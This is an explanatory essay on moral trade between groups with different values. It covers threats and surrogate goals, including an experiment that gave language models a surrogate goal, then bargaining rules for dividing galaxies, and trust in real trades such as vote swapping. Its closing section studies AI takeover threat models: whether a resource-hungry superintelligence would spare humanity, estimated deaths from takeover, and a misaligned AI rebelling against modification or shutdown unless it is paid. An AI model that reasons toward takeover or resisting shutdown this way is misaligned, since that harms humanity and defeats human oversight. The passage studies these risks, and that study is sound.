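A threat is a commitment to do something another party thinks is bad unless that party makes a concession. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. In an ordinary trade, he could refuse and be no worse off than before they met.

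Alice could instead threaten to withhold something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this, because threatening harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. If Bob counts a unit of harm 1,000 times as heavily as a unit of good, then spending 0.01% of all resources on mistreating animals would be as bad for him as losing 10% of all resources. He might give up almost that much to prevent it. If he is also satiable, he would hardly miss his spare galaxies, which makes him an attractive target. People with good moral views may also be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

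Threateners usually gain nothing by carrying out a threat once it has failed, but they may have committed to doing so in advance. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has too, and they can't both have 60%. Alice and Bob could make the same mistake if she bound herself to carry out her threat while he bound himself never to give in.

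### How little harm it takes

Suppose a fraction *t* of all resources goes to carrying out threats, and that the rest goes to the best possible use. If someone counts each unit of harm *w* times as heavily as a unit of good, the value of the future to her is

1 − *t* − *wt*.

The first *t* is the good those resources would otherwise have done, and *wt* is the harm they do instead. When *t* is 0.1% and *w* is 1,000, the future's value to her is 1 − 0.001 − 1 = −0.001. In general, its value is zero when *t* is 1/(1 + *w*).

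| Weight on harm (*w*) | 0.01% of resources go to harm | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | −0.001 | −9.01 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the figures in the last column for weights of 1 and 100. A person can reach a high *w* without thinking that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. As they point out, producing intense misery may take fewer resources than producing an equal amount of joy.

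A linear side gained about 0.5 by settling with a satiable side instead of fighting an even contest. If *w* is 1,000, threats that use 0.05% of resources would cancel that gain, assuming the contest would have led to no such harms.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which moral views, if correct, would make trade likely to lead to a "mostly-great" future, one more than half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. Their verdicts depend on whether value has an upper limit, whether to subtract bads from goods before applying that limit or treat the two separately, and how heavily bads count. They assume that carried-out threats will use a small but meaningful fraction of resources. The last column gives their verdicts if such threats can be prevented.

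| Type of view | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted first, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads subtracted first, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads treated separately | Unlikely; the future is worth at most about zero | Likely |
| Unbounded and linear, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain; plausible only if other views are unusually resource-compatible with it | Unlikely |
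| Unbounded and linear, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In the first row, threats hardly matter because goods are so plentiful. If 0.1% of resources go to harms and *w* is 1, subtracting the harms still leaves 99.8% of the greatest possible total. That is far more than enough for someone whom the Milky Way alone could nearly satisfy.

The second verdict depends heavily on how common executed threats are. If *w* is 1,000 and 0.05% of resources go to harms, the goods minus the harms are still worth about half the universe, or about 500 million times the Milky Way's share. On such a view, the future is nearly perfect. At 0.1%, the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no estimate of *t*, so "unlikely" here amounts to a guess that *t* will exceed 1/(1 + *w*).

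If goods and bads count separately, a much smaller *t* is enough to wipe out the value of the future. Harms that use 0.1% of resources are equivalent to a million Milky Ways of misery. If bads have a limit as low as the one on goods, these harms reach it and cancel everything good, and if bads have no limit, the future's value is far below zero. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the least implausible bounded views may be those that treat goods and bads separately and put no limit on bads, which are also the bounded views on which threats do the most damage. Many people with common-sense values may hold a view like this, since they would be happy with one good galaxy and appalled by a million terrible ones.

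Linear views do badly even in the last column, because preventing threats does nothing to create gains from trade between them.

### Laws and refusals

The obvious remedy is to ban threats. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence, and many do not treat a contract signed under duress as a free agreement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that existing laws leave room for threats that destroy value, which suggests that the line is hard to draw objectively. Blackmail laws typically concern harm to the victim, so if Alice mistreats her own animals in her own galaxy, a court might not count Bob's moral horror as a harm to him. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that everyone would accept an effective ban, or that it would last, since anyone who expected to profit from threats would lose by agreeing to it.

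If a harm is banned outright, nobody has to prove why someone wanted to do it. A ban on torturing animals, for example, would stop Alice from using torture as a threat. Few people lose much from such a ban when hardly anyone values the practice. But bans can't cover everything that somebody objects to. The preservationist objects to settling empty galaxies, so Alice could threaten to settle one he loves, and the utilitarians would not accept any law against settlement.

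People could also refuse to pay, hoping that nobody would then bother to threaten them. This works only if threateners know about the refusal before they commit themselves, as a reply in the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out. If a threatener committed while he still expected his target to follow some other policy, the refusal leads to the worst outcome, in which he carries out the threat.

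### Making threats harmless

Another approach is to make threats less harmful when they are carried out. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines a woman who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. An extortionist might threaten to kill her. To prevent this, she changes her values so that she also cares intensely that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he produces a useless metal sphere and she stays alive. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it a "surrogate goal".

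The method doesn't stop extortion. Baumann wants the woman to give in exactly as often as before, so she may still lose her money. If she became harder to exploit, threateners might punish her for adopting the new goal by harming what she originally cared about.

The extortionist must also believe that she cares about the sphere. People usually judge what others value from how they behave, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. But she does best if the new goal never affects her ordinary life, in which case her behaviour gives him no evidence of it. AI systems might solve this problem if others could inspect their goals directly. The sphere must also be at least as attractive a target as her life, and she may not know how hard each threat would be for him to carry out. If she makes the sphere more tempting to be safe, she becomes easier to extort.

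The problem is worse when many people share a value. If the woman's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to kill her still affects the whole family, while a threat against any one surrogate affects only one person. Moral views can have millions of supporters, so unless everyone who objects to torture adopted the same surrogate goal, an extortionist might still do best to threaten torture.

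Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. In each of 101 scenarios, someone threatened either to harm the model's user or to burn an equal amount of money, and the model was meant to respond to both threats in the same way. Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model decided whether the threat was against the surrogate goal, if so rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

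The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' decisions by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others of that period, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiments tested only the target's behaviour, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and aim at it.

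Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all better off no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate the idea in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* with a version of Chicken in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

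Before playing, they agree to replace every payoff with one halfway between it and 5. If both dare, each now gets −2, and a player who swerves while the other dares gets 3. One way to get −2 is a lottery that carries out the original disaster only 5 times in 12. The new game has the same strategic structure, so both players can expect it to go as the old one would have, but neither does worse in any outcome. They don't have to agree about who would have backed down, which two sides making threats are likely to dispute. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), the players can also disarm by promising not to take certain actions.

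DiGiovanni gives several reasons why parties might refuse such an arrangement. Someone who knows that a failed negotiation will do less damage may demand more, and others may stay out because they expect this. The parties may also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. He also warns in his agenda that early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could make commitments that rule out these arrangements before anyone has thought them through.

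Few people are working on these problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* estimated the total effort on safe Pareto improvements at about 2.5 full-time workers. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked deeply into threats, and that researchers hesitate to publish about them because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

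## How the gain is shared and how the agreement is kept

Two sides that prefer settling to fighting still have to agree on one settlement. In the even contest described earlier, both would accept any division that gives the satiable side a share between half a billionth and a half. Ord leaves the choice among these divisions to bargaining theory, and warns that two parties can lose much of the possible gain through how they negotiate.

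### Two rules for choosing a division

The best-known rule for dividing the gain is Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Among the divisions that both sides prefer to no deal, it selects the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The sides don't have to agree on a common unit of value. If the utilitarians multiplied all their numbers by ten, every product would be ten times as large, and the same division would still have the largest product.

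The table applies the rule to an even contest, in which each side's no-deal value is 0.5. One side is linear. The other is either satiable, with *k* equal to one billionth, or logarithmic, using the earlier formula with *R* = 10²⁰.

| Share given to the non-linear side | Its gain if satiable | Its gain if logarithmic | Linear side's gain | Product, satiable | Product, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
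| Half a billionth | 0 | 0.035 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.017 |
| A billionth | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.475 | 0.238 | 0.199 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.435 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.196 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The satiable side's gain stops growing at 0.5 once it has its billionth, so giving it more only lowers the linear side's gain. Below a billionth, each extra star system adds a great deal to the satiable side's value and barely reduces the linear side's. The Nash solution therefore gives the satiable side exactly its billionth, *k*.

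For the logarithmic side, the product peaks at a little under 2.5%. At the best share, a small transfer raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. The logarithmic side's value at a share *y* is very nearly 1 + ln(*y*)/ln(*R*), so the condition works out as

0.5/*y* = 1 + ½ ln(*R*) + ln(*y*).

Since ln(*R*) is 46.05, the right-hand side is 24.03 + ln(*y*). Both sides of the equation equal 20.3 when *y* is 0.0246. The logarithmic side then gets about 92% of its maximum, and the linear side about 97.5%.

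Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. Each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other side got only its no-deal value, and nothing is wasted. Under this rule, the satiable side gets *k*(1 − *k*/2). If *k* is the Milky Way, with its 250 billion stars, the satiable side gets about 125 stars less than the whole galaxy.

The logarithmic side does better under this rule. It could gain at most 0.485, by taking half of everything, and the linear side could gain at most 0.5. Both sides get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, about 90%, when the logarithmic side gets 5.1% of all resources. The logarithmic side ends up with 93.5% of its maximum value and the linear side with 94.9%.

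So the two rules differ by more than 500 million galaxies, but neither side's value changes by more than three percentage points. Real negotiators might follow neither rule. Because the choice between the two matters so little, a long dispute over it could easily destroy more value than either side would gain by winning.

### Unequal power

Both rules measure gains relative to the no-deal outcome, so a side that would probably win a fight gets more. The table gives the Nash solution for different odds of winning.

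| Chance that the non-linear side wins | Share if satiable | Share if logarithmic | Logarithmic side's value | Linear side's value against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | A billionth | 80% | 99.5% | 20% |
| 90% | A billionth | 22% | 97% | 78% |
| 50% | A billionth | 2.5% | 92% | 97.5% |
| 10% | A billionth | 0.27% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 1% | A billionth | 0.026% | 82% | 99.97% |

The satiable side gets its full billionth in every row, and would with any chance of winning above about two in a billion. Below that, its share is about half its chance of winning, so a one-in-a-billion chance would get it half a billionth. The logarithmic side's share is about 80 times larger when it has a 90% chance of winning than when it has a 10% chance, which gives both it and its opponent a strong reason to arm before bargaining.

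The Nash rule selects the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If the satiable side's share is already secure, it gains nothing from any division, so the product is always zero and the rule doesn't single out a division.

### Bargaining before or after people get rich

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay that the same procedure can give very different results at different times. They consider people with some wants that are quickly satisfied and other, linear wants that never are. If Nash bargaining took place now, these people might get most of what they want from satisfying the first kind alone. Once they are very rich, those wants are already satisfied, and only the linear ones are left to bargain over.

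We can work this out for someone who gets 90% of her possible satisfaction from having a billionth of all resources and the other 10% from a want that is linear in her share:

0.9 × min(*y*/*k*, 1) + 0.1*y*.

Suppose she faces a linear opponent in an even contest for everything, so her no-deal value is 0.5. The Nash solution gives her exactly *k*, which is worth 0.9 to her. Her linear want doesn't affect the result, because another galaxy would raise her gain by a smaller proportion than it would lower her opponent's.

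Now suppose that she waits to bargain until she securely owns her billionth, so that the contest is only over the rest. Her no-deal value is then 0.95, and only the linear want can add to it. She and her opponent now both bargain linearly with equal odds, so they split the rest evenly. She gets half of the universe instead of a billionth of it, although her values are the same. Her satisfaction rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, while her opponent's falls from 0.999999999 to 0.5.

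Early bargaining makes this difference only if the linear want is fairly weak. In this model, the Nash solution gives her more than *k* once that want accounts for more than a third of her possible satisfaction. If it accounts for 92%, as copies did for the person with $10,000 in the earlier example, she gets about 48% of everything even in an early bargain.

Linear parties therefore have a reason to hurry, and everyone else has a reason to wait if they expect to become safe and rich anyway. But someone who waits risks losing the contest before she is safe. In the example, an early deal takes her from 0.5 to 0.9, a much larger improvement than she could win by holding out later. However, a person today may not know that she has a weak linear want, and a buyer with a superintelligent adviser might know it before she does. The buyer could then pay her less than she would ask for if she knew.

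### Whether a lopsided split is fair

Whether it is fair to give one side 999,999,999 parts in a billion depends on what should be equal. If resources should be equal, each side should get half. If satisfaction should be equal, measured as a fraction of the best possible outcome by each side's own standard, the lopsided division is almost perfectly equal. The even split is then very unequal, because it leaves the easily satisfied side at 1 and the resource-hungry side at 0.5.

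Economists often ask whether a division is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. This test avoids comparing satisfaction between people. The satiable side doesn't envy the linear side, because the other galaxies would add nothing to its utopia, and the linear side prefers its own share. But under the Nash solution, the logarithmic side would much rather have the linear side's 97.5% than its own 2.5%. It accepts its share because a fight would be worse. So the Milky Way bargain can't be defended on the grounds that "they don't want any more" when one side values each extra galaxy less but still wants more.

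One objection is that the rule penalises modesty. The satiable side gets little because it asks for little, and a greedier group with the same odds of winning would have got half. A defender can reply that failing to give a person things she has no use for does not wrong her. That reply is good if her modest wants are her own, but weaker if she is modest because she has always been poor or because nobody has told her what a galaxy could be used for.

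An egalitarian may object even if every party is content. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that, on some egalitarian views, making well-off people even better off can be bad because it increases inequality. But a group with a billion times the resources may also have a billion times as many members. If utilitarians fill their galaxies with people who live about as well as those in the Milky Way, there is little inequality between individuals. The objection applies fully if one person owns the galaxies, or if the settlers' lives are far better than lives in the Milky Way could ever be.

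The split might also be unfair to people who never took part in the bargain. Ord notes that a moral trade can make things worse by the values of outsiders, much as a factory can pollute a neighbour's river. He thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, partly because many trades will also please outsiders. The most important outsiders to a permanent division of the galaxies are the descendants of the people who sign it.

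Those descendants may not share their ancestors' values. The formula for the person with a weak linear want also applies here if the 10% is read as the chance that the common-sense group's heirs will hold a linear view. This assumes that the group cares about getting its heirs what they will value. The group should still accept *k* in an even contest, because a 90% chance of complete success is better than a 50% chance. If it thinks its heirs have a 50% chance of holding a linear view, the Nash solution gives it a quarter of the universe. A group that is unsure about its heirs should therefore bargain for much more than it wants for itself.

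If there is a 10% chance that the heirs will hold a linear view, the deal is good only on average. Heirs who hold that view will own a billionth of what they could have used, and will live next to people who own the rest under a contract the heirs never signed.

### Trust in moral trade

The parties have to keep to any division after they agree on it. Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that a moral trade needs: factual trust, that the other party is doing what they promised, and counterfactual trust, that they would not have done it anyway.

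Factual trust is usually easy in a shop, where the customer can see the fruit and the grocer can see the money. It is harder for Victoria and Paul, because she can't watch his meals and their deal has no end date. Ord suggests that the parties check on each other, for instance by looking at donation receipts, and stop if either has cheated. This turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one, in which each side keeps its promise so that the deal continues. They could also put money in escrow, where a third party holds it and anyone who cheats loses their deposit. The deposit has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If breaking a promise would save someone $500 and she has a 5% chance of being caught, a deposit of more than $10,000 would deter her.

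Counterfactual trust is harder, because contract law can't help with it. Even Paul may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian next year without the trade. Long agreements make this worse, since it is harder to guess what somebody would have done in the distant future. Ord thinks trades work best over a short period, such as a year, between friends or people of known character.

He adds that most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, imply that a consequentialist who has already received what she was promised should break the deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to lie or break promises is a more reliable partner. In the Milky Way bargain, the utilitarians get almost everything, and by their own theory they should take the last billionth as well if they can do so safely.

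However, the resource-hungry group would gain little by seizing a billionth of the universe. A 1% chance of losing a millionth of its own resources in the attempt would outweigh the gain. The common-sense group is therefore safer than it would be with a tenth of the universe, provided it can cause even slight damage to an attacker.

A plain division also needs less ongoing trust than a deal about conduct. Once each side has its galaxies, it only has to stay out of the other's territory, and people in the Milky Way would notice an invasion. If the settlers had also promised never to create suffering minds, someone would have to check billions of galaxies, most of which are too far away to send a signal back.

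### Moral trades that people have tried

Vote swapping is the best-documented example. After the 2000 US presidential election, the site Votetrader published a partly estimated count of about 16,000 swaps agreed across all such sites. In about 1,400 of them, a supporter of Ralph Nader in Florida agreed to vote for Al Gore, who lost the state by 537 votes. Nobody knows how many voters kept their promises. The federal appeals court that upheld the practice noted that the sites had repeatedly warned users about possible fraud and advised them to make sure they could trust their partners, according to JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007).

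A 2016 experiment measured both of Ord's kinds of trust. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, worked with a site called TrumpTraders, which paired third-party supporters in swing states with Hillary Clinton's supporters in safe states. The site randomly chose which of 4,500 third-party supporters to match with a partner. Of those it matched, 57% voted for Clinton, compared with 25% of those it left unmatched.

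A safe-state partner who swapped her vote one for one and voted for a third party therefore got Clinton 0.32 extra votes on average. At least 43% of matched voters didn't deliver, though some of them may never have agreed to a swap, and a quarter would probably have voted for Clinton without one. Ballots are secret, so these figures presumably rest on what people said they did. The trade could still be worthwhile, because a vote in a safe state has hardly any chance of changing the result.

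British voters have a similar service, Swap My Vote. Its *FAQ* explains that users must verify a mobile phone number and that partners can contact each other. On election day, the site sends each partner a link to let the other know that they have voted. Either can cancel beforehand. Neither can check how the other voted, and the site asks users not to photograph their ballots. Before the 2024 general election, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) reported that organisers expected tens of thousands of people to take part.

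Matched donations can be much more secure. Repledge planned to cancel out opposing political gifts, and in 2012 it asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees US campaign finance, whether this was legal. The commission split 3–3. Repledge (2015) asked again, saying it would not start without a favourable opinion, and the FEC issued one that November (*Advisory Opinion 2015-08*, 2015).

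Under the approved plan, supporters of two rival candidates would pledge money during a drive of one or two weeks, and each would name a charity. If one side pledged $1,000 and the other $700, then $1,400 would go to the charities and the remaining $300 to the candidate whose side pledged more. The payment company would place a hold on each donor's card, and donors couldn't withdraw a pledge after that, so nobody would have to trust a stranger to pay.

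The plan did not address the problem of counterfactual trust. Someone who already meant to give $700 to a children's hospital could pledge it to a candidate, name the hospital as his charity, and cancel $700 of real donations to the rival at no cost. His only risk was that his own side might pledge more than the rival's, and some of his money would then go to the candidate.

The Repledge platform never ran. The Oxford political scientist Pelc writes in a draft paper, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, that the obstacle in the end was money. The founder estimated that running the platform would cost $2 million, mostly for a system to process card payments.

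Pelc also asked Americans in 2024 whether they would accept a matched deal. Respondents imagined having $100 to give to their own side and meeting someone with $100 for the other side. The first survey had 2,244 respondents. Of those asked about party donations, 86% said they would send the money to a charity instead if the other person did the same, as did 73% of those asked about abortion. A second survey, in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and 83% of its 2,139 respondents said they would accept. Among strong partisans, who are the most likely to donate, 78% did.

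No money changed hands, so these figures probably overstate how many people would really agree. Distrust seems to be a bigger obstacle than principle. When Pelc asked for people's main concern about the deal, 27% of those in the party version said they didn't trust the other person to keep their word. Another 14% said people should not make deals about political or moral beliefs, and only 4% said they would be betraying their own beliefs.

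A completed trade might build trust for the next one. Pelc says in the abstract of *Moral Trade Under Polarization* that trading may reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant of opponents, but the effect in the draft paper was too small to be statistically significant.

Governments and large organisations have gone further than individuals. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc counts more than 140 such debt-for-nature swaps since. Through the Amazon Fund, Norway and other rich countries try to reduce deforestation in Brazil by compensating farmers who would gain from clearing the land. Pelc argues that many modern trade agreements are partly moral trades, in which rich countries offer market access in exchange for stronger labour or environmental standards.

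A donor who pays for a forest's protection over many years can stop paying if the forest disappears. Two sides that permanently divided galaxies would not have that safeguard, because they would exchange everything at once.

### Contracts that nobody can break

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to remove much of this difficulty. They write that it could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so the parties would not need to trust each other. Huge numbers of AI delegates could also search for mutually beneficial deals, using resources that would be tiny compared with the gains. Today most possible moral trades never happen because nobody thinks of them or finds a partner.

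One way to keep the agreement would be to have an AI system carry out the terms, with both sides able to inspect it before they sign. The settlers' probes could carry the same system, so that it could apply the terms in galaxies that nobody on Earth could monitor. This would solve the problem of factual trust between the two sides at any distance, but both would need to trust the system and the people who built it.

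Binding contracts help less with counterfactual trust, which is confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal. A contract can ensure that a majority with common-sense values hands over the distant galaxies, but it can't guarantee that the majority would have kept them otherwise. Good predictions might help if both sides accepted the same predictor. The technology that makes contracts binding would also make threats more credible, so a society that could enforce any contract would need rules about which ones to enforce.

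### Who takes part, and what a majority can forbid

A contract protects only the people who sign it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say concentrated power can block trade, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, whatever that is. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds a particular view and the people who divide the universe are a random sample of everyone.

| People who decide | Chance that at least one holds the view |
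|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Concentrating power is worse for satiable views than for linear ones. Suppose 0.1% of people hold a view. If all of humanity shares resources equally, the view is certain to get 0.1% of them. If 10 people chosen at random hold equal shares of everything, it has about a 1% chance of getting a tenth. A linear view does equally well on average in both cases. A satiable view would be completely satisfied with 0.1%, but with 10 rulers it has a 99% chance of getting nothing unless one of them is generous. In practice, rulers are not a random sample, and a contest for power may select people who want more than anyone else has.

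Spreading power widely doesn't guarantee that trade can happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Suppose 90% of people find a certain kind of digital mind slightly distasteful, while for the other 10% those minds account for most of the value of the future. The ban would pass in a simple vote because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares.

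The minority would gladly give something up to have the ban lifted, though it would have to be something other than galaxies if the majority already had enough of those. Legislators can strike such a bargain by trading votes across bills, but millions of voters who decide one question at a time by secret ballot can't easily do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people sometimes vote to show loyalty to a group, in which case the result may not reflect what they want.

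A majority might also forbid moral trade itself. Officials have already tried. In 2000, California's secretary of state threatened the vote-swapping sites, and the courts took nearly seven years to rule that he had been wrong to do so. Many people may share his unease. Pelc told some respondents how members of Congress trade votes, hoping a familiar example would make moral trade seem more normal, but they became less willing to accept the deal he offered.

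### Selling for ever

Victoria and Paul can end their arrangement whenever they like. If Paul comes to believe that vegetarianism is pointless or that poverty relief does harm, he goes back to eating meat and she keeps her money. A bargain over galaxies can't allow this, because a side that could cancel at any time would be offering very little, and once settlers have filled a galaxy with people, nobody could return it to its former owner without taking those people's homes.

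The contract solves the problem of trust, but it also binds people who no longer agree with it. A common-sense group might give away most of the universe, spend a thousand years talking with superintelligent advisers, and become convinced that total utilitarianism is true. It would have little to regret, because utilitarians would already own what it gave away. But if it came to favour some other linear view, it would have lost nearly everything it now cared about. The utilitarians could also change their minds and have no use for most of their galaxies, but they would have no obligation to give any back.

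The parties could limit the damage by leaving some galaxies out of the trade. For example, they could leave a tenth of all resources unsettled for a million years, and let the common-sense group's heirs claim it if the heirs' values had become linear. Waiting would lose almost none of these resources, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. If there were a 10% chance that the heirs would claim the tenth, the linear side would give up about 1% of everything on average.

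That is 10 million times the price of the Milky Way, though still small next to what either side would lose in a fight. It would also give heirs who wanted the reserve for other reasons a new reason to pretend to have changed their values, or to change them on purpose, and the linear side would have a million years to persuade them not to.

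## AI systems as parties to the trade

A resource-hungry group of people might spare its neighbours out of sympathy, or keep a promise because breaking it would feel wrong. An advanced AI system might want resources just as much and have neither motive. Developers might instead train an AI system to be content with very little, which would make it the easily satisfied party. Some AI systems may also have lives that go well or badly for them, and so have their own moral claim to a share of the resources.

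### Would a resource-hungry AI spare the Earth?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks a superintelligent AI would refuse to give up even a tiny part of its income for a goal it didn't have. He disagrees with people who expect such an AI to leave humanity alone because the Solar System is so large that it would not need the Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and leaves a gap so that light still reaches us. He accepts that the AI would lose very little, about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune, which Arnault doesn't do for everyone who would like $77.

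The lost sunlight would matter even less to an AI that wanted the whole accessible universe, because it would lengthen Armstrong and Sandberg's six-hour launch of probes by only about ten microseconds. A delay to the AI's expansion would matter more. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually use. By Ord's figures, a year's delay would lose about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is consistent with Greenblatt's estimate.

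People might hope to get their sunlight by trading, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, the two countries need only 25 and 45 hours for the same food.

This calculation compares trading with leaving the other country alone, and omits the option of taking its land. Suppose people could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 1 to an AI, while the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth 1,000 to it. The AI would do better to take the sunlight than to buy everything people made. Yudkowsky compares people in this position to horses after the arrival of cars, when their work was not always worth the price of their hay.

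People could also offer not to fight. A linear AI should accept, for the same reason as any other linear side in a winner-takes-all contest. In return, it should leave people the whole Milky Way unless it thinks its chance of losing is below about one in a billion.

People have strong bargaining power until the AI is almost certain to win, and almost none afterwards. An agreement made before then would help only if it still bound the AI once the AI could safely break it.

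### Whether slight concern would be enough

Without such an agreement, people would have to rely on the AI caring about them. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared would spare them. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and Yudkowsky argues that wanting it matters far more than the size of the fortune. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the Solar System wouldn't even need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

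Paul Christiano thinks it plausible that an AI would care a little about human preferences, just as people give some weight to the preferences of other creatures. Very little concern would be enough, because a trillionth of 10²² stars is still 10 billion stars, more than one for everyone alive. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people was closer to 50% than 99%. He also wanted Soares to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing them.

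Yudkowsky doubts that an AI with slight concern for some things would happen to care about humans. If the billionaire Bernard Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more to choose from. Yudkowsky also suspects that training would leave an AI with perhaps a hundred jumbled goals, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy. One such goal would be enough to make the AI resource-hungry.

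The same jumble of goals might include some concern for people. If goals arose at random, that concern would be less likely than a desire for more energy, because many goals would make an AI want more energy and few would make it want the people now alive to flourish. But the goals would not be entirely random, since developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping people. Much of the disagreement is about how far that training would shape an AI's minor goals.

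An AI's slight concern for people could also take a form they would not welcome. For example, it might grant their wishes without considering the consequences, so that only those who worded their wishes very carefully survived. Even an AI that cared nothing for people might have a reason to spare them. Greenblatt mentions that aliens might compensate it for keeping people alive, or that it might do so as part of an implicit bargain with distant civilisations.

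None of this would protect people during the takeover. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might still kill billions if that made its victory more likely, because sparing them would then risk much more than a month of delay. In a reply to Greenblatt, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that people would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

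### Training an AI to be satisfied with little

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that developers train AI systems to need very few resources. They consider a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) that wants only to make paperclips. People would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its goal, so it has little reason not to rebel. Paying it would give it something to lose. But if it values resources linearly and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, it will want at least half the universe. People may be unwilling to pay that much, and the AI may not believe them if they offer it.

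Thornley and MacAskill would therefore train AI systems to treat resources as having steeply diminishing returns. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Their suggested formula for its satisfaction is

1 − e^(−*αw*),

where *w* is its wealth in dollars and *α* sets how quickly its satisfaction levels off. In their main example, *α* is 0.01. The AI then gets 63% of the greatest possible satisfaction from $100 and 99.97% from $800. Owning the universe would add almost nothing.

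Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it for cooperating. It should still cooperate for about $394. In general, if its chance of taking over is *p* and its chance of being paid is *q*, the smallest payment it will accept is

−ln(1 − *p*/*q*) / *α*.

A linear AI in the same position would want at least *p*/*q* of the universe. The table gives the results of both formulas for other odds.

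| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay | Least payment to the risk-averse AI | Least share for a linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 | 11% |
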